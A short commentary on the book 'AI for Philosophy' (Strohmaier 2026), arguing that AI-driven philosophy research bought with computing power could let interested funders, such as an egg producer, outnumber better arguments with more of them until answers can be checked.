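*AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier 2026) welcomes a future in which AI drives much of the research in philosophy and progress depends more on money for computing. A foundation could then buy in an afternoon research that used to take a fellow four years. But a company with a stake in the answer, such as an egg producer, could also buy research supporting the opposite conclusion. Until somebody can check the answers, the side with more computing may have more arguments but not better ones.
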